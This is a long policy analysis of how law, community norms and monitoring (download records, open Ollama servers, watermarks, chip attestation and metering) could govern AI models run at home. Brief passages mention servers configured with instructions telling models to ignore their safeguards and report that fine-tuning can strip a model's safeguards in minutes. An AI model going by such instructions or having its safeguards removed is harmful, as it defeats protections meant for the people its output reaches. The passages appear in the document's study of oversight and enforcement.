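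In an open project, the maintainers can refuse a harmful feature, but they can't stop someone from copying the code and adding it. Such copies, called forks, are usually a strength. For example, one forum member turned the popular program llama.cpp into KoboldCpp to get a more stable version. But people who dislike a project's rules can also leave and take the software with them.

Users of local AI also have less reason than fishers to monitor each other, and better rules can't change that. A fisher who takes too much leaves less for the neighbours, whereas copying a model leaves just as much for everyone else. The victims of fraud or a fake image usually have no connection with the forum, and they can't take part in monitoring because they don't know who ran the model.

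Local users all depend on the willingness of companies to publish weights and of governments to allow it, and misuse can reduce that willingness. If investigators traced a serious attack to an open model, it could lead to restrictions on everybody. This gives the community a selfish reason to discourage misuse, and its leading members might act on it. But some forum members argued that once enough models are public, laws against them become pointless. Anyone who believes this has less reason to protect the community's reputation.

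### What community norms can do

Norms work best when they are easy to follow. The Open Source Initiative cites data from Hugging Face showing that about 200 models, or 0.01% of the total, account for nearly half of all downloads. A small number of developers and repackagers therefore choose the default settings for many people. If they include a filter that is switched on, or a program that stops an AI agent from deleting files without permission, many users will leave it alone. Anyone who needs something else can change it, so legitimate users lose little.

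Warnings are useful for harms that people want to avoid. A home user may not know that small models invent facts more often than large ones, or that fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken a model's refusals. Forum members already report when a highly rated model fails their own tests. Some also have the skill to find hidden backdoors and insecure code, and could report those in the same way. McDuff and colleagues suggest a public channel for complaints about licence violations, modelled on an existing question-and-answer site for open source. Somebody would need to check the complaints, since an angry rival could also file one.

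Disapproval can also affect people who don't see the harm they do as harm. Someone who regards a fake sexual image of a colleague as a joke may think again if friends treat it as abuse. This pressure comes mainly from people who know the user personally, so a technical forum may matter less than a school or workplace.

None of this restrains a person who intends harm. A fraudster can read the forum's advice without posting, download a model that someone else has altered, and ignore the licence and the default settings. Members can refuse to help with an openly criminal request, but most technical questions look the same whatever their purpose. Somebody who asks how to run a larger model on a given graphics card might be writing a novel or thousands of phishing emails. Occasionally a person with criminal intent boasts or makes a revealing request, which other members can report, but a competent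 criminal has no reason to tell them.

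## Laws aimed at the private user

People can't opt out of the criminal law, whereas they can ignore a forum's advice or a developer's licence with little consequence. Legislators who want to reach someone running a model at home have four main options. They can forbid people to own certain models, require a licence for the user or the device, impose duties on anyone who runs a model, or punish the harm people do with one.

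| Design | What the authorities must prove | Whom it burdens | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid ownership | That the person had the model and, in most versions, knew or should have known what it was | Every owner, harmless or not | A British offence covering tools made to produce child abuse images |
| Require a licence | That the person ran a model, or owned a device, without one | Every user, before anyone has done wrong | None known for running AI at home |
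| Impose duties | That the person failed to do something, such as keep a filter on | Every user the duty covers, for as long as they use the model | EU rules for professional users |
| Punish results | The harmful act, the person's responsibility for it and usually intent or carelessness | People who cause or attempt harm | Laws on fraud, hacking and sexual deepfakes |

The earlier a law applies, the more people it burdens who would never have caused harm. Punishing people only after they cause harm leaves ordinary users alone, but the victim has usually suffered by the time the police have a case.

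Licensing is the rarest design. Most countries require radio amateurs to hold a licence, and the requirement works partly because others can hear unlicensed stations. A closer comparison is France, which once required official authorisation to use strong encryption software but removed all restrictions on its use in 2004. The nearest example for AI so far is OpenAI's 2026 agreement to let the US government approve or reject each customer for GPT-5.6, which was possible only because OpenAI ran the model. If the Czech survey of local users is roughly right, a Czech licensing office would have several hundred thousand applicants, and the people it most wanted to refuse would have the least reason to apply. Licensing graphics cards instead would mostly affect people who use them to play games.

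Duties are lighter, but a government must be able to check that people comply. Sokhansanj observes that AI regulation tends to be designed for AI that runs in data centres, which officials can find and inspect.

Laws that punish results don't depend on where the model ran. By April 2025, 35 American states had laws on sexual deepfakes, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). In California, since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). A person who runs an agent on a home computer therefore can't use that defense, though the victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

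### What the EU leaves out

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on people and organisations that use AI, which it calls deployers. The definition in Article 3(4), in the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes anyone using a system "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". Article 2(10) also exempts individuals from deployers' obligations when their use is "purely personal".

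The exemption depends on what the person is doing, not on the device. Someone who uses a local model to sort family photographs has no duties under the Act. If the same person uses the same laptop to screen job applicants for a small business, they become a deployer. The Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use, so once the high-risk rules take effect, that person will have to follow the provider's instructions, supervise the system and keep its logs.

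*Recital 13*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, repeats the exemption but acknowledges that private use of some types of system can affect other people. Legislators left those effects mostly to other laws, and the Act expressly preserves EU rules on data protection, consumer protection and product safety.

Those rules apply only in limited ways to private use at home. The EU's data protection regulation also exempts purely personal or household activity. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2003 that putting other people's details on an open website fell outside the equivalent exemption in the earlier law. A person who used a local model to compile a dossier on a neighbour might therefore break data protection law only by publishing it. Consumer and product safety rules mostly bind businesses that sell things.

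A 2011 EU directive requires member states to criminalize making or possessing child sexual abuse material, including realistic images of children who do not exist. States may exempt realistic images that a person makes and keeps solely for private use, if the person used no real abuse material to make them and there is no risk that they will spread. Whether generating such an image at home is a crime can therefore depend on the country.

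The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The amendment adds two bans, which are set to start on 2 December 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the first covers systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the second covers systems that make child sexual abuse material.

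The bans cover using such a system as well as selling it, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* notes that the prohibition works differently for providers and deployers. A private person isn't a deployer, so the ban on use probably doesn't apply to someone who runs a "nudifying" program at home for private purposes. National criminal law may still apply to the pictures.

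The bans are more likely to affect whoever supplies the program. A system is illegal if its purpose is to make such material. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, it is also illegal if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate safety measures". A good filter may be enough for a hosted image generator, but users can switch off a filter that comes with downloadable weights, so the authorities will have to decide whether it counts as adequate. If they decide it doesn't, a developer may have to keep the relevant material out of the training data.

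### A ban on possessing the tool

The United Kingdom has the clearest possession offence for AI. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a thing for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The government's factsheet on the Act says the offence will also apply in Scotland and Northern Ireland. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the wording covers a complete model, a small add-on that changes what a model draws, and a website that runs either one. The images include photographs, computer-made pictures that look like photographs, and some drawings.

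Prosecutors must show that the tool was built or altered for this purpose and that the defendant made, had or supplied it. They don't have to show that anyone used it to make an image. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and a sentence of at least a year puts the offender on the sex offenders register.

Defendants have to prove any defence themselves:

| Who is charged | Defence |
|---|---|
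| Someone who possessed the tool | It arrived unrequested, and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time |
| Someone who possessed, supplied or offered it | They did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect |
| Anyone | They acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings |
| Intelligence staff, and people working for or with the regulator Ofcom | They acted as part of specified official functions |

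Internet companies have separate protection. A company that merely carries the data commits no offence, and neither does a host that did not know what a user had uploaded and removed it promptly on finding out. Hosts therefore have a strong reason to act on complaints.

The factsheet explains why the government wanted to ban the tool as well as the images. Making, possessing or distributing such images was already illegal, but owning a model fine-tuned to produce them was not. Offenders train models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some make large profits by selling these models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such material, found a web page linking to models that could depict 128 named victims of abuse. It also identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The factsheet reports this as a 26,385% increase, which implies about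 13 videos the year before.

The government says the offence will not criminalise developers of ordinary AI models that other people misuse. Ministers can also authorise organisations to possess the banned tools for testing, which can help a developer find out whether people could adapt its next model in this way.

The offence did not take effect when the Act became law. Datalaw's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 new offences* explains that some parts of the Act started on 29 April and others on 29 June, while the rest need further regulations. In July the official text still marked section 72 as prospective, with no start date, so nobody can yet judge from prosecutions how well the offence works.

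A neighbouring provision, *Purported intimate image generators*, punishes people who make, adapt, supply or offer tools for creating fake intimate images, but not people who only possess them. A likely reason is that adults can consent to intimate images, so such a tool could have a lawful use. A tool for making child abuse images has no lawful use apart from police work and testing.

### Stanley, Anderegg and the American home

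The US Constitution makes it harder to punish private possession. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police searching a man's home found three reels of obscene film, and Georgia convicted him of possessing them. The government may ban the sale of obscenity, a narrow legal category of sexual material that is patently offensive and has no serious value. But the Supreme Court overturned the conviction, holding that the government's power to control obscenity does not extend to mere possession at home.

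The Court made an exception for child abuse material in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) because Ohio was trying to protect the children in the pictures and destroy the market for the pictures, whereas Georgia had tried to control what a man thought. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court refused to extend this reasoning, which rested on harm to real children, to images made without any real child. It struck down a federal ban that covered such images whether or not they were obscene. Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law against obscene images of minors, including minors who don't exist.

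Steven Anderegg's case tested that law against a model running at home. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the appeal court's opinion. According to prosecutors, Anderegg installed the image model Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added components that let it draw genitals, and wrote prompts to exclude adults. They say he produced hundreds of realistic images of young children in sexual poses or acts and sent some to a minor on Instagram. Meta, which owns Instagram, reported the messages in October 2023. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with transferring them to a minor. They conceded that the images did not depict an actual child.

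The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed. On 25 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal. The government had argued that such images can help abusers groom children, make abuse seem normal and sustain the market for real abuse material. It also argued that realistic fakes make it harder to prove that a child in another picture is real. The court replied that the Supreme Court had rejected all these arguments in 2002 and that a lower court could not overrule that decision.

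Prosecutors also argued that Congress's power over interstate commerce applied because the laptop and the software had crossed state lines. The court rejected this argument because Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too. Had it accepted the argument, almost nothing on a home computer would have remained protected.

| Sexual material | Can the government punish possession at home? |
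|---|---|
| Obscene material showing adults | No (*Stanley*) |
| Images of real children being abused | Yes (*Osborne*) |
| Innocent pictures of real children altered to look sexual | Not decided by the Supreme Court in the 2002 case |
| Images of invented children that are not obscene | No (*Free Speech Coalition*) |
| Obscene images of invented children | No, in the Seventh Circuit (*Anderegg*) |

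The ruling is narrow. Anderegg still faced the other three charges, including production. Someone who generates an image on a laptop produces and possesses it almost simultaneously, and the appeal did not decide whether the Constitution protects private production. Receiving such images is also different from keeping them, and in *United States v. Eddie Seaton* another appeals court upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images of children.

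The law may also change. Two of the three judges in Anderegg's appeal asked the Supreme Court for new guidance. They noted that researchers had found hundreds of real abuse images in a major dataset used to train image models. If generated images depend on a supply of real ones, the reasoning in *Osborne* might apply, but the court had too little evidence to decide. The child-protection group PACT makes a similar argument in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) and urges the Supreme Court to reconsider.

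None of these cases involved a ban on possessing a model. An American version of the British offence would raise the unsettled question of whether weights count as speech. If they are only a tool, *Stanley* would give their owner little protection, because the Court said governments could still ban possession of things like drugs, firearms and stolen goods. The owner has a stronger case if weights are expression, but the Court also said there could be compelling reasons to forbid some recorded material, such as defence information that could injure the country. A government might use that reasoning to ban a model containing detailed information about weapons. A ban on child abuse tools would probably have the best chance in court if it covered only models trained on real abuse or made to depict a real child.

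### Senator Hawley's bill

In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek's R1 alarmed American investors, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. It would have banned the import of any AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after it became law. The bill defined this technology to include anything that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, including memory chips and hard drives made to run AI. It would also have restricted exports, joint research and investment.

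Latin Times reported that Americans who knowingly downloaded a Chinese model could face 20 years in prison or a $1 million fine. Those are the maximum criminal penalties in the export control law the bill refers to. A downloader would have been at risk, but several conditions had to be met before such a sentence was possible.

The main uncertainty is whether downloading a file counts as importing it. The bill borrows its definition of "export" from existing law but does not define "importation". A court could reasonably decide that downloading a Chinese file from abroad is an import. It would have more difficulty deciding this if the file came from an American server, because somebody else had already brought it into the country.

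Prosecutors would also have had to prove that the person acted "willfully", which in American criminal law usually means knowing that the conduct was illegal. The civil penalties did not require this, so a hobbyist who had never heard of the law could have faced a large fine without risking prison. The ban did not cover possession or use. Anyone who had downloaded Qwen before the ban took effect could have kept running it, though updating it later might have been illegal.

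The bill also served its stated purpose poorly. *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, a statement from the senator's office, calls DeepSeek "data-harvesting". That may be a fair worry about an app that sends conversations to China, but not about a downloaded model. Gupta and Reddie argue in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (2025) that the bill risked holding back American research and technical leadership, the opposite of its purpose.

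Congress has not passed the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. The policy database AGORA lists it as proposed only, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. By July 2026, the Atlantic Council essay on Chinese models had cited the bill as an earlier form of the bans then under discussion in Washington.

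### The right to compute

Some American states have moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025 Montana became the first to pass a law protecting people's right to own and use computers and software. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) defines "computational resources" broadly enough to include hardware, algorithms and machine learning, so it covers a model on a laptop.

The Act says that restrictions on privately owning or using these resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This resembles strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that American courts apply to laws limiting fundamental rights. The state must have an aim of the highest importance and no less restrictive way to achieve it. The word "demonstrably" suggests that the state also needs evidence.

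The test would affect the four designs very differently. Permits count as restrictions, so a licence for home users would need a compelling justification. A ban on owning general models would be even harder to defend, because the state would have to explain why it could not punish misuse instead. Laws against fraud or hacking would be largely unaffected, because the Act protects only lawful purposes. The Act itself requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy.

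The Act would probably permit a narrow ban on child abuse tools. It lists protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes as a compelling interest. That example concerns distribution rather than possession, but the list is not exhaustive.

The Act binds only state and local government and cannot override federal law, so it would not have shielded a Montanan from Hawley's bill. A later legislature can also repeal it. Its key sentence is badly drafted. It refers to restrictions "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights", and a court could read this as describing every restriction on computing or only those that infringe some other right.

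Bills elsewhere use similar language, often based on a model text from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts bills for state lawmakers. Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026) reports that the group warned broad licensing could keep newcomers out and slow software development.

| State | What happened |
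|---|---|
| Montana | In force since 2025 |
| Ohio | A House committee reported an amended bill on 10 June 2026 |
| New Hampshire | The 2026 bill went to further study and did not become law |
| South Carolina | Introduced in January 2026 and sent to committee |
| Idaho | Failed in committee |

Montana appears to be the only state with such a law so far. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* is more explicit about private ownership because it protects "possession" by name. It is weaker in that it restrains state agencies and local governments but expressly excludes the legislature, which could still ban a model by statute. Its list of compelling interests is slightly wider than Montana's and includes protecting minors and vulnerable people from deepfakes generated without consent, even if nobody distributes them.

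Supporters say these laws protect personal liberty. In *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026), the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, argues that access to computing extends rights people already have. It also says, incorrectly, that Montana requires a shutdown mechanism for certain AI systems; the legislature replaced that requirement with the risk management policy before passing the bill. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports critics' view that large companies could benefit most, because the same wording makes it harder for a town to regulate a data centre. Both sides have a point, because "computational resources" covers both a hobbyist's laptop and a company's server farm. A legislature that wanted to protect only the laptop could have written a narrower definition.

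### Can a possession ban work for general models?

The British offence can be narrow because the banned tool has almost no lawful use, and its owner can usually tell what it is from its name, its sample pictures or where it came from. Neither is true of a general language model. If a million people owned a certain uncensored model and 100 of them planned serious harm, a ban on possessing it would criminalise 9,999 harmless people for every dangerous one. The harmless owners would include novelists, and security staff who use such models to study attacks.

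A ban must also specify which files it covers. A government could publish a list of digital fingerprints, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. It could instead ban every model above a certain level of hacking or biological ability. Owners would then have to test their models to know whether they were breaking the law, and the result could change when they connected the model to a search tool. The fairest version would name particular models and their close derivatives, but each new release would make the list out of date.

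A single-purpose tool can be hard to distinguish from a general one. Anderegg allegedly started with a general image model, added components that could also draw adults, and used prompts to produce the illegal images. The British offence might cover his altered copy, but prosecutors would have to prove why he had altered it. It would not cover an unmodified copy of Stable Diffusion, even if the right prompts could make it produce illegal images, because nobody had made or adapted it for that purpose. The law would then have to rely on the ban on the images. As general models improve, fewer offenders may need an altered one.

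Supporters of possession offences reply that these laws let the police act before anyone is hurt. If officers search a computer and find a model built to depict a named child, they can charge its owner without waiting for pictures or proving that deleted ones existed. This is a strong argument for the British law, because punishment afterwards can't undo the distribution of an abuse image and the law interferes with almost no legitimate activity.

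The same argument has some force for general models, especially where the harm could be catastrophic. Punishment cannot make up for an epidemic and may not deter someone willing to start one. But early action helps only if possession is evidence of what the owner intends. Owning a child abuse generator is strong evidence of intent, but owning a capable chatbot is almost no evidence at all. A ban would still lead hosting sites and software makers to stop supplying the model, and some opportunists would give up. It would also take the model away from law-abiding defenders, while the most determined attackers kept their copies.

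Legislators can get some of the benefit by banning possession with a criminal purpose. The UK's Fraud Act 2006 already makes it an offence to possess an article, including a program or electronic data, for use in fraud. Prosecutors could therefore charge someone who had set up an ordinary language model to write scam messages, even if no victim had yet lost money. They would need evidence of the plan, such as saved prompts, a list of targets or messages to an accomplice. A criminal purpose is harder to prove than possession alone, but requiring it means the offence doesn't cover someone who has the same model for lawful work, such as writing a novel.

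## Whether private use can be detected and the rules enforced

Saved prompts or a list of targets can prove that someone set up a language model for fraud, but the police first need a reason to search that person's computer. Bans, licences and duties all face this difficulty. The compliance condition represents it as q, the chance that somebody notices a breach, which is close to zero when a person uses a model alone. A government might try to raise q in seven places.

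| Where to look | What it can show | What it can't show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download records | That an account or address fetched a file | Who ran the model, and why | Records on millions of lawful users |
| Network traffic | A large transfer from a hosting site | What a model does offline | Monitoring of every household |
| Internet scans | Model servers that accept outside connections | Machines with ordinary settings | Small |
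| Software on the device | Programs, files and possibly prompts | Devices without the software | A standing search of private machines |
| The chip | Which software is running, or how much computing it does | The user's purpose | New hardware and someone to license it |
| Marks in the output | That a certain model probably wrote a text | Who ran the model | Cooperation from every program that runs models |
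| Seizure | Files, prompts and results | Anything before the police have a suspect | Skilled examiners' time |

### Download records and network traffic

A hosting site can log the time, file and internet address of each download, and the account if the user has logged in. For a general model, this record is weak evidence of misuse, because many people download even uncensored models for harmless purposes. It is stronger evidence when the file has a single purpose, which is also why possession offences suit such files better than general models.

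How much enforcement intrudes on privacy depends on whose records it covers. A court can order a site to hand over one suspect's records without affecting anyone else. A rule that made sites identify every user and keep logs for years would create a record of which models millions of people had chosen to read, write or study with, and it would still miss files that people share directly with each other.

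An internet provider sees less than the hosting site. It can tell that a household downloaded 15 gigabytes from Hugging Face, but encryption hides which file it was, and many video games are larger. A model that works as an agent may later send traffic when it browses or posts messages, but the websites that receive this traffic can judge it better than the provider can.

Electricity use reveals even less. An RTX 5090 draws at most about 575 watts, so eight hours of constant work uses up to about 4.6 kilowatt-hours, whether the owner is running a model or playing a game. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that training the large model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, and even at that scale power readings can't be used to distinguish AI from a climate simulation.

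### Model servers left open to the internet

Researchers have directly counted one group of self-hosted models, those that run on Ollama and can be reached from the internet. A standard Ollama installation accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so nobody outside can see it. Some owners change this setting to use the model from another device, and one common packaged version accepts requests from other machines by default. Without a firewall, anyone on the internet can then connect, because Ollama doesn't require a password.

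*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a year of daily internet scans for such servers, ending in February 2026. The scans found 152,137 addresses in total but only 16,059 on the last day. A quarter of the addresses appeared on a single day, and the median address appeared on five days. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 servers in 130 countries over 293 days. These totals don't measure how many people run models locally. If 10 million people did, 16,059 would be less than 0.2% of them, even if all of those servers were in people's homes.

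Most of the servers probably aren't on home connections, though the two studies disagree about how many are. Xu and colleagues looked up each address's registered name and identified 6% as home connections and 24% as cloud or hosting companies, but 57% had no name to look up. SentinelOne classified servers by network instead and put 56% on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home broadband. When it grouped the same data into broader tiers, telecom and residential networks accounted for 32%. Between 16% and 19% fitted no category.

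A scan shows which models a server offers and which version of Ollama it runs. SentinelOne also found at least 201 servers with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards, but it didn't see what people asked. Servers are usually left open through carelessness, so an open server doesn't suggest that its owner is doing anything wrong. The owner may even be the victim, because strangers can use the machine to write spam at no cost to themselves. Police who traced the spam to that address would find the owner instead of the spammer.

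The counts are more useful for security than for policing. Ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for 47% of Xu and colleagues' observations, so warnings from those companies could reach many careless owners. Owners clearly need some prompting, since at most 2.9% of the addresses running a version with one of five known flaws had upgraded by the end of the study. SentinelOne notes that often no company has the power to switch off a server on a home connection.

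### Software on the device

Sokhansanj writes that nobody can monitor local AI from outside without hacking into the device. The alternative is monitoring software already installed on it. Employers use such software on work laptops, where they own the machine and can tell staff what they have installed. Antivirus programs compare files with lists of known malware on huge numbers of personal computers, so the technique is well proven. But people install antivirus software because they want to find malware on their computers, whereas a scanner for forbidden models would serve someone else's purposes.

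It could check for known files, which is the least intrusive option and works best for a short list of single-purpose tools. It could check for any program that runs models, but that would flag everyone who runs a model locally. Or it could read the prompts, which would reveal the most about intent but would also collect the therapy notes, legal drafts and personal thoughts that people run models locally to keep private.

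Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a study of controls on models in use, observes that monitoring individual queries is legally closer to intercepting communications than to financial reporting. It is unsettled whether existing privacy law would allow such monitoring, even for hosted models. Monitoring use on personal devices would also be difficult in practice. Apple and Microsoft could add a scanner to their operating systems, but volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, and no single company could be told to change them all.

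### Marks in the output

A program can also mark the text that a model writes. In one common design, a secret key and the previous token divide the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", and the program nudges the model towards green tokens. A reader notices nothing. Someone with the key counts the green tokens, G, in a text of T tokens and calculates

z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

About half the tokens in ordinary text should be green. If 140 of 200 tokens are green, the z-score is 5.7, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in ten million ordinary texts.

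The developer of a hosted model can watermark everything the model writes. On a home computer, the user's own software picks the tokens, so the watermark is there only if that software adds it, as with voluntary content labels. Even a perfect watermark identifies the model, which millions of people may have, rather than the person. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, therefore treats watermarks as a way to make AI output less anonymous after the fact, and concedes that skilled attackers often defeat them.

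### How a chip can prove what it runs

If the software on a device belongs to its owner, a regulator might prefer to rely on the chip. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari falls back on hardware control for models on consumer machines, which have "no shared monitoring substrate at all". Ansari also rates 20 controls, such as usage accounting, output filters and customer identification, and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use, but these ratings apply only to models that large companies serve. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

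*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes several hardware controls, including trustworthy measurements of what a chip has computed and checks on its location. Most depend on attestation, in which a chip proves to a remote party what software it is running.

The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes what others need to check the chip's signatures. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it. Later, a verifier, such as a customer or a regulator, sends the chip a random number, which is new each time so that an old answer can't be reused. The chip signs the number together with the fingerprints and sends back the result. The verifier checks the signature to confirm that the chip is genuine, and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software.

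Nvidia's H100 already has most of this, including keys fixed at manufacture, a start-up process that accepts only signed software, and signed reports. It can also run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read. Cloud customers use these features to keep their data from the company that owns the server. On a home computer, the chip would instead report on its owner to an outsider.

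The approved software would also have to fingerprint the weights to prove which model is running. That is practical for a hospital with one approved model. A regulator of home users would need a list of acceptable models, and Hugging Face alone hosts millions of models, each with its own fingerprint. The regulator could either approve only a few hundred popular files, which would outlaw most hobbyists' work, or allow unknown models and learn very little.

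Attestation also does not reveal the user's purpose. Neither does a meter that counts a chip's operations, because generating a thousand scam emails takes about as much computing as generating the same length of text for a novel.

### Why the proposals are about data centres

Supporters of controlling AI through computing power give three reasons it can work. First, large training runs are detectable because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. Second, governments can exclude buyers because very few companies make advanced chips. Third, computing operations can be counted. These reasons are much weaker for a single graphics card at home. Ansari's hardware study rates another 20 controls by how close they are to use. The last column of the table below applies those ratings to a home computer.

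| Readiness | Examples | Would it reach a home computer? |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, site inspections, export controls | Hardly, except by limiting which cards a country can import |
| Near-term | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registers, location checks by software | Only through registration of devices at sale, or on devices that connect |
| Needs research | Metering on the chip, off-switches, proof of how a model was trained | Only if manufacturers built it into new consumer chips |
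| Speculative | Training runs that several governments must approve | No |

Location checks could help to find smuggled data-centre chips, but they do not show what a laptop's owner is doing with a model. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

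Metering and off-switches would come closer to controlling use. In one design, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip each hold a limited allowance of computing. As the allowance runs out, the chip stops working properly unless it receives a new signed licence. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up at most 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. In another scheme, a chip whose licence has expired slows to 1% of its normal speed.

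Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and a further 4 years to become widespread. No working prototype exists. The H100's current features weren't designed to withstand someone with physical access to the chip, which home users normally have. Ansari thinks a chip needn't be tamper-proof if tampering costs more than complying for most people and leaves evidence for inspectors to find, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors put on equipment. This standard is sensible for a few thousand data centres but not for private homes, because evidence of tampering is useful only if somebody visits, and no government could inspect hundreds of millions of computers.

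### The devices people already own

A rule for new chips would not change existing ones. Suppose that 500 million computers in use can run a useful model, and that owners replace 15% of the remaining old ones each year. Four years after controlled chips go on sale, 52% of the old machines, or about 260 million, would remain in use. After eight years, 136 million would remain. If manufacturers began development in January 2027 and took between 18 months and 4 years, the four-year mark would fall between mid-2032 and early 2035, with roughly half of the old machines still running without controls.

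Gomes considers a similar problem with older data-centre chips and thinks it is manageable. Governments also let old equipment run for years when they phased out leaded petrol and the gases that damage the ozone layer, and they succeeded because they controlled what was newly made. The comparison works for harms that add up across many machines, but not for a harm that one person can cause with a single old machine.

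Old computers can also run more capable AI each year because small models keep improving, whereas old cars don't burn more leaded petrol each year.

Some consumer devices already restrict what their owners can run. Game consoles accept only programs signed by the manufacturer, and many PCs have a security chip that can report what software loaded at start-up. That report covers the operating system but not what the graphics card computes afterwards. A PC that worked like a console could enforce a list of approved models, but its manufacturer would then decide which programs anyone could write and run on it. A Montana law requiring this would have to meet the demanding test in the state's Right to Compute Act.

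### The case for moving control to hardware

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes the fullest argument for accepting open weights and controlling the chips that run them. Gomes argues that because files are easy to copy, restricting distribution pushes users towards foreign hosts and unofficial channels that nobody can audit. Poorer countries suffer most, because few of them can train their own models. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects made in a small number of factories. If chips carried verifiable controls, governments could let weights circulate freely and still limit what people did with them.

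The paper proposes three starting rules:

- Training runs above a set size must leave a signed record.
- The most capable models must be tied to particular approved machines, so that nobody can run unauthorised copies.
- Controlled hardware must check in at intervals, and loses some of its abilities if it doesn't.

Devices without a connection could hold a licence that they check locally and renew from time to time.

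These rules suit data centres much better than homes. A 27-billion-parameter model is far smaller than the models the second rule is meant for. The first rule would miss the change that matters most for misuse, the removal of a model's safeguards, which Gomes reports can be done in minutes with a few dozen training examples. A threshold low enough to catch so little computing would also catch much ordinary work. Ansari cites a similar warning that lowering limits to stop attacks by small models would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

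If 300 million home devices had to check in every month to renew their licences, and 99.9% of renewals worked, 3.6 million renewals a year would fail. Some of the people affected would be using a local model because they have no reliable internet connection.

Gomes discusses the political objections. A government that can switch off dangerous computing can also switch off the computers of a newspaper or a favoured company's competitor, and surveillance systems tend to acquire new purposes. Foreign buyers may avoid chips that another state can disable. Gomes proposes requiring several parties to approve any restriction, logging every use of the power, making the rules expire unless renewed, and giving civil society groups a right to inspect and object. These measures would make abuse harder, but they wouldn't help much in a country whose government controls all the parties.

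Chipmakers might also not agree to it, because they would have to sell consumers a product that does less than last year's. For data-centre chips, Gomes suggests rewarding them with easier export licences, but that is a weak incentive for makers of gaming cards, which already sell freely in most countries.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Gomes uses the history of encryption to support the move to hardware. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the software was easy to copy and spread anyway, and in 2000 the government lifted most of the limits. Gomes argues that model weights are more like encryption software than centrifuges.

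In 1993 the American government announced Clipper, a chip that would encrypt telephone calls but let police with legal authority listen, using a key split between two government agencies. Adoption was voluntary, and few people wanted a phone the government could unlock when they could get encryption without that feature. A researcher found a serious flaw in 1994, and the plan was abandoned within a few years. Moving control into hardware therefore didn't solve the political problem of getting people to accept it.

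A compulsory rule on the largest AI models would be harder to avoid than Clipper was, because those models need chips that few companies can make, whereas any ordinary PC could run encryption software. Small models also run on an ordinary PC, so a rule on them could be avoided as Clipper was.

### Screening ten million people

Suppose one of these methods could sort harmful users from harmless ones, flagging 99% of serious offenders and wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Suppose also that there are 10 million local users, of whom 1,000 are serious offenders.

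| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Innocent users | 99,990 | 9,899,010 | 9,999,000 |
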